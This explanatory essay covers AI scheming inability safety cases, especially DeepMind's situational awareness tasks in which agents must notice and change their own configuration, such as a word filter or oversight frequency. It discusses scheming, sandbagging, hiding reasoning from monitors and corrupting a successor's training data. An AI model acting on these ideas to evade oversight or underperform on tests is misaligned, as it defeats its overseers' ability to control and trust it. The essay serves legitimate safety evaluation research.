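# Situational awareness tasks as evidence that an AI model cannot scheme

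## What a scheming inability argument is

A scheming inability argument is an argument that an AI model is safe to use because it lacks an ability it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly and deliberately pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Part of its evidence came from tasks that a model can complete only if it notices some fact about its own deployment, such as a setting that limits it, and acts on it without being told. The models failed most of these tasks, and outside reviewers have since disputed how much the failures prove.

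### Scheming and situational awareness

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* explains scheming by analogy to a stock trader who wants to earn as much as possible in a field where breaking the law often pays better than following it. A trader who breaks the law while keeping clean-looking books is scheming, and is harder to catch than one who breaks it openly.

In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) define scheming as a model concealing objectives that differ from the ones its developers intended, and pursuing them by planning over several steps. The objective can be anything the model would have a reason to hide. Much harmful behaviour falls outside this definition, such as getting a drug dose wrong by mistake or helping a criminal who asks for help. Balesni and colleagues worry about, for example, a model that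 quietly spoils the safety research it was asked to do, or tampers with the training data of its successor.

Situational awareness is a model's ability to gain knowledge of itself and its circumstances and use it to pursue a goal. By analogy, a new employee whose long report keeps printing incomplete might work out, without being told, that her account has a page limit, then find the setting and raise it. She has both learned a fact about her own position and used it, as the definition requires. A chatbot that correctly names the company that made it has shown only that it has the knowledge.

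According to Balesni and colleagues, a model that schemes must first realise that someone with opposing goals has influence over it through oversight, and must then act on that realisation. It is hard to see how a model could do this while knowing nothing about its circumstances. DeepMind calls the minimum knowledge that severe harm by scheming would require "basic situational awareness", but Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, object that DeepMind never defined that level precisely.

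### Safety cases, and three grounds for calling a model safe

Arguments of this kind usually form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from older industries such as offshore petrochemicals, where a company may have to submit a safety case that the regulator must approve before granting a licence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that following fixed design rules did not push companies to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case therefore has to explain why the inspections an installation has passed show that it is safe enough for its stated use, rather than just list them.

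In a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the argument persuades, so the burden of proof lies on the developer. The developer also normally writes the case and has an interest in its success, which makes it especially important that the argument be "defensible", a requirement that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes in its definition. Buhl and colleagues also report a standing criticism from other industries that safety cases can create false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review.

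*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible grounds for the argument by what each assumes about the model.

- **Inability:** the model cannot do the harm. A toddler in front of the vault is no threat, guard or no guard.
- **Control:** the model might be able to do the harm, but safeguards would stop it. A skilled burglar is in the room, and so are the cameras and the guard.
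- **Trustworthiness:** the model could do the harm and would not try. This is the honest locksmith.

Clymer and colleagues add deference, in which humans rely on credible AI advisers to judge whether other systems are safe, but they expect it to matter only for much more powerful AI.

A formula from Balesni and colleagues shows where each ground does its work:

P(harm by scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

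An argument that the model is unable to scheme lowers the first factor, and trustworthiness lowers the middle one. Control lowers the last, as does an argument that the model would be too weak to do serious damage even if it schemed. The product is small if any factor is close enough to zero, so a developer can try to base the whole case on one of them.

In practice, the grounds for arguing that a model is safe overlap. Inability in the strict sense of Clymer and colleagues has to hold even for a model running on unmonitored servers. A scheming inability argument generally makes the weaker claim that the model is too bad at hiding to get away with serious harm. But a model only needs to hide where somebody is looking, so the argument depends on oversight as well as on the model's abilities.

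Developers began with inability arguments mainly because they already had the means to make them. Testing whether a model can do something dangerous was established practice by 2024, and Buhl and colleagues observe that the reports published with new models arguably made inability arguments without calling them that. By contrast, Balesni and colleagues judged the science behind alignment arguments (arguments that a model's goals match its developer's) too immature to be the main support for a safety case. An inability argument avoids this problem because developers don't need to establish a model's goals if it cannot cause the harm.

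However, the argument stops working once models become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests "strong" for the confidence they can give and "weak" for how well they will work on very powerful systems. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends the point to control arguments, which also need the model's abilities to stay below some threshold. The argument is harder still to sustain for situational awareness, because developers are trying to build that ability. Barrett and colleagues point out that it makes a model more useful, since a system that understands its circumstances can do more work unsupervised.

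In the neighbouring field of cyberattacks, inability arguments were already becoming harder to sustain in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework. It described a response of stronger monitoring, alignment and containment, which shifts towards grounds other than inability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly rebuilds DeepMind's own case around control measures. It finds that many defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a step) that would defeat a case based on inability alone do less damage to the rebuilt one. It even says there is a strong case for removing the inability branch.

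### The logical form

Stripped of detail, the argument runs:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs ability A and ability B.
2. This model lacks A or lacks B.
3. Therefore this model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

H stands for "the model can cause severe harm by scheming", and A and B each stand for the model having a capability that this requires. The premises are H → (A ∧ B) and ¬A ∨ ¬B, and the conclusion is ¬H. If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. In DeepMind's version, A is basic situational awareness and B is stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and avoid being caught by it as well as the most skilled humans can.

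Because of the "or" in premise 2, the developer has to establish only one of the two gaps. This also helps when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the tests leave a 20% chance that the model has A and a 10% chance that it has B. The chance that it has both is then at most 10%, however the two abilities are related. Multiplying the two figures gives 2%, but that is correct only if having one ability makes the other no more likely. Abilities in AI models tend to improve together, so the developer would have to justify the 2% figure separately.

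The situational awareness tasks support one half of premise 2, the claim that the model lacks A. They have no bearing on premise 1, the claim that severe harm requires both abilities. Premise 1 is about the world in which the model works, and a developer has to defend it by analyzing how the harm could come about.

Getting from the tasks to "the model lacks A" takes a smaller argument inside the larger one:

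- A model with basic situational awareness would pass these tasks.
- This model fails them.
- So this model does not have basic situational awareness.

The tasks here are proxies for a real-world ability that is too dangerous or too vague to test directly. Clymer and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can open an account on an online labour marketplace, instead of whether it can survive on the internet and gather money on its own. Testers can easily count failures, but it is harder to defend the claim that a model with the real-world ability would pass the proxy task.

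### Why a failure proves less than a pass

A model that completes a task has usually shown the ability that the task tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists an exception that applies here: a model might try one configuration after another until something works, without understanding its situation at all. Still, there are fewer likely explanations for a pass than for a failure. Barrett and colleagues mention that a model may be aware of its situation and still fail because it gives up too early, handles its tools badly or cannot solve the local problem. It might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A test score is in this sense a lower bound on what the model can do.

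The likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference. For a failed test it is

P(fail | lacks the ability) ÷ P(fail | has the ability)

The numerator of the likelihood ratio is how often a model without the ability would fail, and the denominator is how often a model with the ability would fail anyway. If the ratio is 1, the failure is equally likely either way, so it isn't evidence for or against the ability. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence of inability.

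Take an invented task and 200 invented models, half of which have the ability.

| | 100 models that lack the ability | 100 models that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the task | 95 | 50 |
| Pass the task | 5 | 50 |

The ratio for a failure is 0.95 ÷ 0.50, or 1.9. Someone who began with even odds and then saw a model fail should think it about 66% likely that the model lacks the ability (95 of the 145 models that fail), so a failure is only modest evidence. The ratio for a pass is 0.50 ÷ 0.05, or 10, and the same person should be about 91% confident after a pass that the model has the ability (50 of the 55 that pass). A pass changes the odds by a factor about five times as large as a failure on the same task does.

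How much additional tasks help depends on how independent their failures are. If ten such tasks were independent, the likelihood ratios for ten failures would multiply to 1.9 to the tenth power, which is over 600. But if one shared weakness, such as trouble with a clumsy text editor required in every task, causes all the failures of capable models, the other nine failures are to be expected after the first, and the combined ratio stays close to 1.9. Barrett and colleagues raise likelihood ratios in their review but decline to publish any, partly because the tests overlap and partly because the probabilities would be highly subjective. That seems right. The ratio is most useful for showing developers that they need to reduce its denominator, the probability that a capable model would fail the test anyway.

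### Elicitation and scaffolds

Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability on a test. A careful prompt can raise a model's score considerably, but fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on examples of people doing the task, is a stronger method. If a model still fails after this training, Clymer and colleagues regard that as strong evidence of inability, at least for the strategies that the examples contain. If good elicitation cut the failures among able models in the table from 50 to 5, the likelihood ratio for a failure would rise from 1.9 to 19, and a failed test would justify about 95% confidence that the model lacks the ability.

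Situational awareness is awkward to elicit in this way. The task is difficult only because nobody mentions the limit, so a prompt that hints at it gives the answer away, as do examples of people finding it. Testers can fix broken tools and allow more attempts, but the strongest coaching would replace the ability they want to measure.

A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. The same model can chat with users in one scaffold and work as an agent that runs programs for hours and keeps notes in another. Clymer and colleagues warn that testers are unlikely to find the best scaffold for a given task, so someone may later get better results from the model than the testers did. Barrett and colleagues add that a scaffold can itself supply situational awareness. Prompts describe the setting, tools return facts about the system, and a memory file may hold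 what an earlier session discovered, so a model can read about a limit it would never have found on its own.

One partial remedy is a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of each task, because a model that fails those too is less likely to succeed at the original task with a better scaffold. Buhl and colleagues include the margin in the case. Their illustrative example allows for one year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, and the developer must write a new case once real gains exceed that allowance.

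## 2023 to 2024: from quizzes to tasks, and the first safety-case template

### Asking models what they know

Early work on situational awareness concentrated on what a model knows. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) set three conditions for calling a model situationally aware. It must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, be able to recognise which of those stages it is in, and know that all of this applies to itself. They explain the last condition with a story in which Brad Pitt wakes up with severe amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He doesn't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

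Berglund and colleagues were concerned about safety testing. Papers and code that describe safety tests end up in the text that models learn from, so a model might one day recognise a test it has read about, pass it at the first attempt and behave differently after release. The researchers thought the models they studied had weak situational awareness at best, so they measured one ingredient of it, which they called out-of-context reasoning. This means using a fact learned in training that does not appear in the prompt.

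Researchers fine-tuned language models on written descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always answers in German. Then they asked the models, in English, how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary question. The prompt did not mention German, the training text contained no examples of Pangolin's replies, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. To answer correctly, it had to recall the description and act on it.

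Before this training, the largest GPT-3 model scored 2% across the seven chatbots. Training on 300 identical copies of each description raised the score to 6% at most, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the marking. With 300 differently worded versions of each description, the score rose to 17%. In a harder variant, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two separate facts. The best model scored 9% on this variant. Larger models did better. Even the smallest models learned to repeat the descriptions correctly, but they improved much less at following them.

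In a last experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained small models by trial and error to write film reviews, with a reward of up to 1 for a positive tone and a bonus of 10 for writing in German. After 500 training steps, models that had been trained on descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time. Their reward was almost ten times that of models trained without the descriptions, which never found the bonus. So a fact learned in training can help a model find a reward that it would miss through trial and error alone.

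However, the chatbots were fictitious, so a model could score well without knowing anything about itself. Berglund and colleagues accept that even a score near 100% would not show a dangerous form of situational awareness.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in July 2024, tests models on facts about themselves. Fronsdal and Lindner (2024) describe it in *MISR* as a benchmark that relies on direct questions about a model's capabilities or attributes. Direct questions are easy to mark, but they don't test whether a model notices these facts unprompted.

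### Making models act on the answer

Google DeepMind's report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), describes tests of whether Gemini Pro and Ultra could reason about and modify the computing infrastructure around them when they had an incentive to do so. Without hints, the models were generally unable to notice the opportunity.

DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, from March 2024, called this ability self-reasoning and defined it as deducing facts about oneself and using them to pursue an objective. In one task, the model has to send an email containing a particular swearword, but a filter outside the model alters its messages. The model has to realise that it did not make the changes, find the filter's word list and edit it. Another task concerns the model's context length, the amount of text it can work with at once. The easier versions of these tasks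 give more hints.

Fronsdal, at Stanford, and Lindner, at DeepMind, rebuilt both tasks with open code and added others. Each task has a stated job and an unstated one. For example, the model might have to solve arithmetic problems in limited time while a setting in its own configuration slows its replies. It can start on the problems at once, but it does better if it explores first, finds the setting and changes it. The testers check whether the model solved the problems and whether it changed the setting.

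Some of the other tasks use a broad idea of "self". In one, the model has a calculator program that returns obviously wrong results, and it must repair the program instead of trusting it. In another, it explores an unfamiliar computer and then answers questions about it. In a simulated peer review, the model's goal is to get its own paper accepted, and it has to notice that the marks it gives other papers affect its chances. Fronsdal and Lindner include these tasks because an agent in practice consists of a model and its tools, working among people or other programs. But a model could fail to spot a broken calculator and still know that someone is monitoring it, so the tasks closest to the concern about scheming are those in which the limit applies to the model itself.

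Fronsdal and Lindner gave each model ten attempts at each task. The commercial models, which included Claude and GPT-4o, did best, though Google's open model Gemma 2 came close on several tasks. Scores fell as the hints became less helpful, and no model passed the hardest versions in any of its ten attempts. Fronsdal and Lindner suggested that current systems might lack the self-reasoning needed to cause significant harm through misalignment. This was a small inability argument, made a few months before DeepMind based a much more detailed one on eleven tasks of its own.

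### What an agentic task adds, and what it mixes in

An agentic task is a test in which the model acts through tools over several steps instead of answering a question. To pass an agentic situational awareness task, a model has to notice the relevant fact without being told, see that it matters for the job, and use it. A model that manages each of these three steps 80% of the time, given that it managed the one before, passes about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The final score doesn't show which step went wrong.

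This kind of task is closer than a quiz to what a schemer would have to do, because a scheming model would have to consider its oversight without being asked. But a model may also fail because it uses tools poorly, gives up too early or is unwilling to make the change.

Fronsdal and Lindner tried to separate out tool skill by running simpler versions alongside the full tasks.

| Version | What the model faces | What a failure suggests |
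|---|---|---|
| Base | The ordinary job, with no limit or fault in the way | It cannot do the job |
| Explicit | The job and the limit, with instructions for changing the setting | It cannot carry out the change |
| Full | The job and the limit, with few hints or none | It did not notice the limit, or one of the other problems |

The best models completed the base versions most of the time and the explicit versions about half the time. Fronsdal and Lindner concluded that the low scores on the full tasks came from a lack of self-reasoning. The base results support this, but the explicit results support it less than Fronsdal and Lindner suggest. A model that always noticed the limit would still fail about half its attempts if it were only as good at changing the setting as these models were when told how. The likelihood ratio for a single failure could then be no higher than 2, since a model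 capable of self-reasoning would fail with probability 0.5.

Ten attempts may help a great deal or hardly at all. If each attempt were like an independent coin toss, a model that always noticed the limit would fail all ten only once in 1,024 times. But the model would also average one half if it could always make the change in half the tasks and never in the rest, and testers would then learn nothing new by repeating the tasks it could not do. In the hardest self-modification tasks, the agent also shuts down if the new setting violates constraints described in the accompanying documentation, so a model could notice the limit and still fail by changing it carelessly.

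Persistence is harder to isolate. An attempt ended when the model chose to stop or reached a fixed number of turns, so a model that would have checked its settings after one more disappointing result gets the same score as one that would never have checked them. The explicit versions can't distinguish the two, because a model that already has the setting's location doesn't need to keep looking.

Commercial models sometimes refused on ethical grounds to take part in the peer review task, so Fronsdal and Lindner also built a party-game version in which players rate one another's jokes. The same problem could arise in DeepMind's email task, where a well-behaved model might understand exactly what the filter does and leave it alone because it thinks it shouldn't change it. That failure would reflect the model's propensity (what it tends to do), not its ability (what it can do).

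Carefully written system prompts raised performance by 5 to 20%, depending on the task. Fronsdal and Lindner took this as a sign that the models had abilities that did not appear in normal use, and their published results all use the prompt that worked best. They also found that the few passes on the context length task came from luck rather than self-reasoning.

A separate experiment combined self-reasoning with concealment. A weaker model read the tested model's written reasoning and tried to spot reasoning about changing its own settings. It missed 1.7% of cases and raised false alarms in 3%. But when the researchers made the tested model act without writing out its reasoning, it kept 40 to 60% of its unmonitored performance. A monitor that reads reasoning therefore works well only while the model needs to write that reasoning down. This became an important condition in the arguments that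 developers might base on such tasks.

### Two kinds of inability

In November 2024, Balesni and colleagues published a template that set out how tasks like these could support a safety case about scheming. Balesni had already worked on *Taken out of context* and the Situational Awareness Dataset, and Lindner co-wrote the template, DeepMind's 2024 paper and *MISR*. Because of this overlap, agreement among these papers about which tasks matter is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

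The template distinguishes two inability arguments. Scheming inability means that the model cannot come up with scheming as a strategy and carry it out. Harm inability means that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. Situational awareness tasks are relevant to the first argument. For the second, Balesni and colleagues propose testing for dangerous skills such as cyberattacks or weapons development, and they add sabotage of AI systems, sabotage of AI research and persuasion of powerful people to the list.

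Balesni and colleagues use "scheming reasoning" for the ability that a model lacks if it is unable to scheme. Once a model with this ability recognises that it is being overseen, it can play along for the time being, get around the overseer or try to change the overseer's goals. They sort this reasoning by how easy it is to detect. It is visible if a person or another AI system reading the model's outputs would easily spot it, obfuscated if it appears in the outputs in a form that a reader could miss, and hidden if it does not appear in them at all. Whether a model can scheme unnoticed can also depend on the job it is given. It may be unable to if it must write out every thought for a monitor, but able to if it has a private notepad.

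A developer also has less to show in a scheming inability argument, where one missing ability is enough, provided that scheming requires it. For a harm inability argument, the developer has to rule out every serious route to harm, because a single overlooked route would defeat the argument.

Balesni and colleagues give three example tasks for visible scheming reasoning. One is DeepMind's email task. In another, a model guarding a server has to allow for attackers who can read its plans. In the third, a model with a strong goal of its own finds out that its developers want something else, and has to behave as they want in training while pursuing its own goal once deployed. They think a developer could argue that a model cannot scheme if it does not pass more than half of such tasks with high consistency. They set the bar low to leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, so passing more than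 half would not prove that a model can scheme. They do not derive the one-half figure from data, and they say that a real test would need a large range of tasks for each ability. Even so, outside reviewers later treated the proposal as some support for DeepMind's choice of threshold.

### What each argument has to assume

In the template, the developer tests for a dangerous capability by mapping the abilities that could lead to harm and how they depend on one another, designing tasks for each ability, running the tasks, and combining the results into an estimate of the overall capability. Both inability arguments rely on four assumptions about this process.

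First, the map must be complete, which is hard for a developer to know because a new model may have abilities that nobody thought to include. Balesni and colleagues recommend putting a lot of effort into threat modelling (working out in advance how harm could occur), consulting a varied group of experts, and revising the map as research advances. They acknowledge that there is no agreed way to check that the map is complete.

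The tasks must also cover all the relevant kinds of situational awareness. Otherwise the developer needs good grounds for thinking that a model that fails the existing tasks would fail the missing ones too. How abilities carry over from one task to another was still an open research question. For example, a model that fails to notice a limit on its message length might still notice a security monitor. Balesni and colleagues suggest automating more of the task writing, so that developers have to make fewer of these guesses, and studying how abilities emerge and transfer.

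The tasks must also be realistic enough that performance on them predicts performance in deployment. Balesni and colleagues think some mismatch is unavoidable and expect it to grow as models take on longer and more complex work. More tasks, a wider range of task designers and scrutiny by outside experts would reduce the mismatch. Realism is especially hard to achieve for situational awareness tasks, because a company's network contains far more clues about the model's circumstances, and far more irrelevant detail, than a small test environment with one odd setting.

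The fourth assumption is that the testers have got the model to perform close to its best. Balesni and colleagues recommend using modern scaffolds, repeatedly finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and fine-tuning on correct examples where possible. The assumption also requires that the model is not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A developer could argue that the model is incapable of sandbagging, monitor it for signs of sandbagging, or train it on examples of good performance to make underperforming difficult. The training only works if the examples come from something at least as capable as the model and show the methods that suit it best. For example, a model that is better at solving physics problems by simulation may look less capable than it is if it is trained on solutions that use equations.

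One of these answers is circular in the case of scheming. A developer can normally rule out sandbagging by showing that the model cannot reason about scheming. But Balesni and colleagues point out in a footnote that this argument does not work when the tests are meant to measure the abilities that sandbagging requires. Situational awareness is plausibly one of them, because a model has to recognise a test before it can decide to fail it. The developer would have to assume that the model lacks situational awareness in order to trust the test results meant to show it.

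The scheming inability argument rests on a fifth assumption, that a model that cannot scheme will not cause the kind of harm people fear from scheming. A malicious insider could train a model to plant weaknesses in code under certain conditions, and the model would not need to understand or invent the plan. Such a model might fail every situational awareness task and still cause the harm. Balesni and colleagues suggest three ways to support the assumption. The developer can show that tight security kept anyone from tampering with the training data, that the model could not cause the harm even after such training, or that monitoring in deployment would catch it.

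The harm inability argument does not need this fifth assumption, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe by following anyone's plan cannot cause one by following its own. But the argument still depends heavily on the map being complete, and it gets harder to defend each time the model gains a useful skill.

### An example in which both arguments fail

Balesni and colleagues worked through a hypothetical case in which a company wants an AI agent to prepare training data for other models. The agent can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours, a level they expected leading developers to reach by early 2026. The danger is that the agent might corrupt the data to influence the models trained on it.

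The imaginary developer first tries to argue scheming inability. To guard against weak elicitation and sandbagging, it fine-tunes the model on a random half of the scheming tests and scores it on the other half. The model does well on most of the tests for visible scheming reasoning and shows basic ability at obfuscated scheming reasoning. Since people will not always be watching the agent's reasoning on this job, the developer has to abandon the argument. It cannot argue harm inability either, because the model passes many of the tests for causing harm, and the agent succeeds about half the time when instructed to corrupt the data in a simulation of the job.

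The developer turns to control instead. After three rounds in which one team designs safeguards and another tries to beat them, the estimated chance of a successful attack falls from about 50% to 0.75%. All these figures are invented, including the results of monitoring methods that nobody had yet validated in this way. The example is still informative about what Balesni and colleagues expected, because neither inability argument holds in their illustration of the template, even though the model in it is only slightly more advanced than those of the time.

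Buhl and colleagues had made a similar forecast a month earlier. They expected early safety cases to rely on inability, but doubted that such arguments would remain the main focus in the long run. If capabilities kept accelerating, models would eventually cross the thresholds, and developers would then have to argue that the models would not use those capabilities to do unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues noted that methods for making this second kind of argument were much less developed, and that the stakes would probably be higher by the time anyone needed them.

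The forecast gave no date, and inability arguments were still in use the following summer. In *Gemini 2.5* (July 2025), Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the critical capability levels in the company's risk framework. The four areas tested included deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. The model showed some ability in all four areas.

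## Mid-2025: Google DeepMind's eleven situational awareness tasks

DeepMind's finding on deceptive alignment came from two sets of tests, one for stealth and one for situational awareness. The situational awareness set has eleven agentic tasks, which DeepMind published in spring 2025 and was still using in November, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

### An ordinary job with something in the way

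In each task, the model works as an agent on a Linux computer. It has access to configuration files that control how it runs and, in some tasks, to the code of its scaffold. Editing this code changes the model's working conditions but not the neural network itself.

In these tasks, the model receives an ordinary assignment, but some fact about its deployment prevents it from finishing. *Gemini 2.5* describes them as tests of whether a model can reason about itself as an agent inside a deployment environment and intervene on that environment to serve a goal. In many of them, the model has to realise, without being told, that it can give itself more options. In DeepMind's stealth tests, by contrast, the testers give the model a devious objective and measure whether the model can achieve it without raising suspicion.

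Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of the tasks for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes how an attempt runs in more detail. The model chooses a tool, sees the result and decides what to do next, for up to 80 messages (about 40 turns) by default. If it gives up, the software encourages it to keep going.

This encouragement partly solves the problem of models giving up too early, which affected Fronsdal and Lindner's tasks. But a model may use its extra chance to repeat the approach that just failed, so the encouragement helps with persistence more than with exploration.

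The companies, people and email addresses in the tasks are fictitious but realistic. The designers avoided obviously fake data because a model might realize from it that it was being tested.

### Nine settings, a faulty tool and a log

Barrett and colleagues examined the tasks for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found that nine of the eleven follow one pattern, in which the model must realise that it cannot complete the assignment unless it modifies a configuration file. In the other two, it has to repair a broken tool or find information in logs. Barrett and colleagues later objected that the nine similar tasks should not count as nine independent pieces of evidence.

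The task names in Inspect Evals match this count. Going by those names and DeepMind's descriptions, the tasks sort as follows.

| What the model has to notice | What it has to do | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on its output, its messages or its context length | Change the setting for the cap | 4 |
| A delay that slows its work | Change the setting behind the delay | 1 |
| A tool or a part of the file system that it cannot use | Change the setting that controls access | 2 |
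| A word filter, or how often oversight takes place | Change the setting for the filter or the oversight | 2 |
| A tool that does not work properly | Repair the tool | 1 |
| Useful information in the system's logs | Find the information and use it | 1 |

Several of the ideas had appeared in earlier tests. DeepMind's 2024 tests included a word filter and a limit on context length, and Fronsdal and Lindner had used slow replies and a faulty calculator. The 2025 set contains two context length tasks, labelled "instrumental only" and "irreversibility only". The labels suggest that DeepMind was separating two difficulties, seeing that a longer context would help and avoiding a change that cannot be undone. If one task combined them, its result wouldn't show which difficulty caused the model to fail.

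The tasks also differ in how much they resemble the behaviour that worries researchers. The oversight task is the nearest match, because a scheming model would need to know how closely people were watching it. The output cap task is a weaker match. An engineer who asked for a long document might be pleased if the agent raised the cap by itself, but probably wouldn't want it to reduce its own oversight.

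### The limit on output tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, so a limit on output tokens caps how much a model can write. In the task built around this limit, the assignment requires more text than the limit allows, and the model has to raise or remove the limit without being told to.

An attempt can go wrong at any of six points:

1. The model has to see that its text has broken off.
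2. It has to work out that a limit on its own output is the cause.
3. It has to look for the setting and find it.
4. It has to decide to change the setting.
5. It has to make the change correctly, with a high enough value and without damaging anything else.
6. It has to return to the assignment and finish it within the turns it has left.

The first point is not trivial, because the model has to check what it produced and may mistake the broken text for a finished answer. Even if it detects the problem, it might attribute it to the wording of its answer and try again with different wording. If the cap applies to every message, it could also cut short the model's reasoning about the cause.

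Similarly, the word filter task doesn't present quite the same obstacle to every model. In Inspect Evals' version, the filter by default also censors the model's written reasoning. Testers need to switch this off for OpenAI's reasoning models, which return their reasoning in encrypted form and need it back unchanged.

According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind divides situational awareness into knowing facts about language models and their deployment, being able to use those facts for a goal, and seeking new information. In the token task, a model needs knowledge to identify the cap as the cause, and it needs to seek information to find the setting. Using what it has found means changing the setting, which also depends on its willingness and technical skill. A model could have all the relevant awareness and still write an invalid value into the file.

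The criterion for success varies by task. According to Inspect Evals, the scoring generally checks whether the agent changed the configuration correctly or whether it solved the assignment in the end. These measures can give different results. A model that notices the cap and delivers the long text in several short pieces has solved the assignment and shown that it understood the limit, but it would fail a check of the setting alone. Another model might raise the cap correctly but then run out of turns, which would fail a check of the finished text.

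### The results for the models of May 2025

DeepMind ran the tasks on leading models available in May 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best models passed two of the eleven tasks.

| Result across all the models | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| At least one model passed | 3 |
| Models succeeded only rarely | 2 |
| No model ever succeeded | 6 |

Between them, the models passed three of the tasks, but no single model passed more than two. A developer who tested only one model would therefore have slightly underestimated what models of that generation could do.

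*Gemini 2.5* gives more detail for one of them, the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind gave the model 50 attempts at each task, with a scaffold that had it reason step by step and reflect on its work. It never succeeded on eight of the eleven tasks. Its best result was 21 successes in 50 attempts (42%) on "Disabled Tool", in which it had to change its configuration to give itself access to more tools.

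This version of Gemini succeeded at least once on three tasks, while the models as a group succeeded at least once on five. Other models therefore solved at least two of the tasks on which it scored zero, so its failures on those two can't be explained by the tasks being impossible or broken.

Fifty failures in a row are fairly strong evidence that a model rarely succeeds under the same conditions. If attempts are independent, a model with a 6% chance of success would fail all 50 less than 5% of the time. But a model with a 1% chance would fail all 50 about 60% of the time, and a company may run an agent far more than 50 times. One success at raising a word limit would do no harm, but a 1% chance of finding out how oversight works would be more worrying, because the failed attempts might go unnoticed. The 50 attempts also share a scaffold and a set of prompts, so they are much weaker evidence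 of how the model would do with different ones.

The 42% result shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could sometimes notice a restriction on itself and remove it without being told. Since it scored zero on most of the other configuration tasks, its success seems to have depended heavily on the kind of restriction. A missing tool may be easier to notice than a delay or a cap, because it stops the work at once and gives the model something specific to look for.

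It is less clear how often a model had to succeed to pass a task. According to Inspect Evals, DeepMind counted a task as passed if at least one of the 50 attempts succeeded. That rule doesn't fit the published results, because DeepMind separated the tasks that models passed from those they rarely solved. The March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro also had some success on three tasks, although DeepMind reported that the best models passed only two. DeepMind therefore seems to have used a stricter standard. A later score of three out of eleven could reflect looser counting rather than improvement.

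### Easier versions of the same tasks

Inspect Evals also published results for "easy" and "hard" versions of the tasks, using the data that DeepMind released in April 2025.

| Model | Easy versions passed | Hard versions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April preview) | 10 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| o4-mini | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

In DeepMind's 2024 tests, the easier versions gave the model more hints. If that is also the main difference here, the gap between the easy and hard results supports the view that noticing was the hard part. A model that could not edit a configuration file would fail the easy versions too. The easy results also make it unlikely that faulty test software caused most of the failures.

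However, scores on the easy version may exaggerate how reliable the models were. Inspect Evals runs each task ten times by default. If one success in ten counts as a pass, a model that succeeded in only about 21% of its attempts at each task would be expected to pass ten of the eleven. Such unreliable technical skills, combined with the difficulty of noticing the limit, could bring success on the hard version close to zero.

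The results for GPT-4o and Claude also warrant more caution than those for Gemini, because the files that simulate the deployment are tailored to Gemini. Inspect Evals lists adapting them to other models as future work. A Claude model might reasonably be unsure whether the configuration applies to another company's model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored equally, which suggests that this didn't matter much, but neither passed enough hard versions to reveal a small disadvantage.

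### Missing awareness, missing curiosity or restraint

DeepMind found that models often failed because they did not notice their limitation or did not attempt the necessary change. It took this as a sign that they lacked situational awareness, or the curiosity to explore their deployment environment. *Gemini 2.5* reports similar results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which partly displayed situational awareness but most of the time failed to understand its setting and intervene in it. The model often failed to reason through its situation and find a credible strategy, and it sometimes struggled with planning and long tasks.

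The distinction between awareness and curiosity matters for an inability argument because a model can fail the token task for lack of either. One model might open the configuration file, read the line that sets the cap, and keep rewriting its answer as if the line were irrelevant. This would be good evidence that it lacks awareness, since it could not connect what it read to its own position. Another model might never open the file, in which case its failure would not show what it would have understood from reading it.

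Whether a model looks around is partly a habit that a new prompt or a little more training can change. Testers could check whether this habit explains the failures by telling the model to explore the system before it starts work, which would give away much less than a hint about the cap. If scores rose sharply, the original failures would have come mostly from not looking around, weakening the developer's case that the model was unable to pass. If scores barely moved, the case that the model lacks situational awareness would be stronger.

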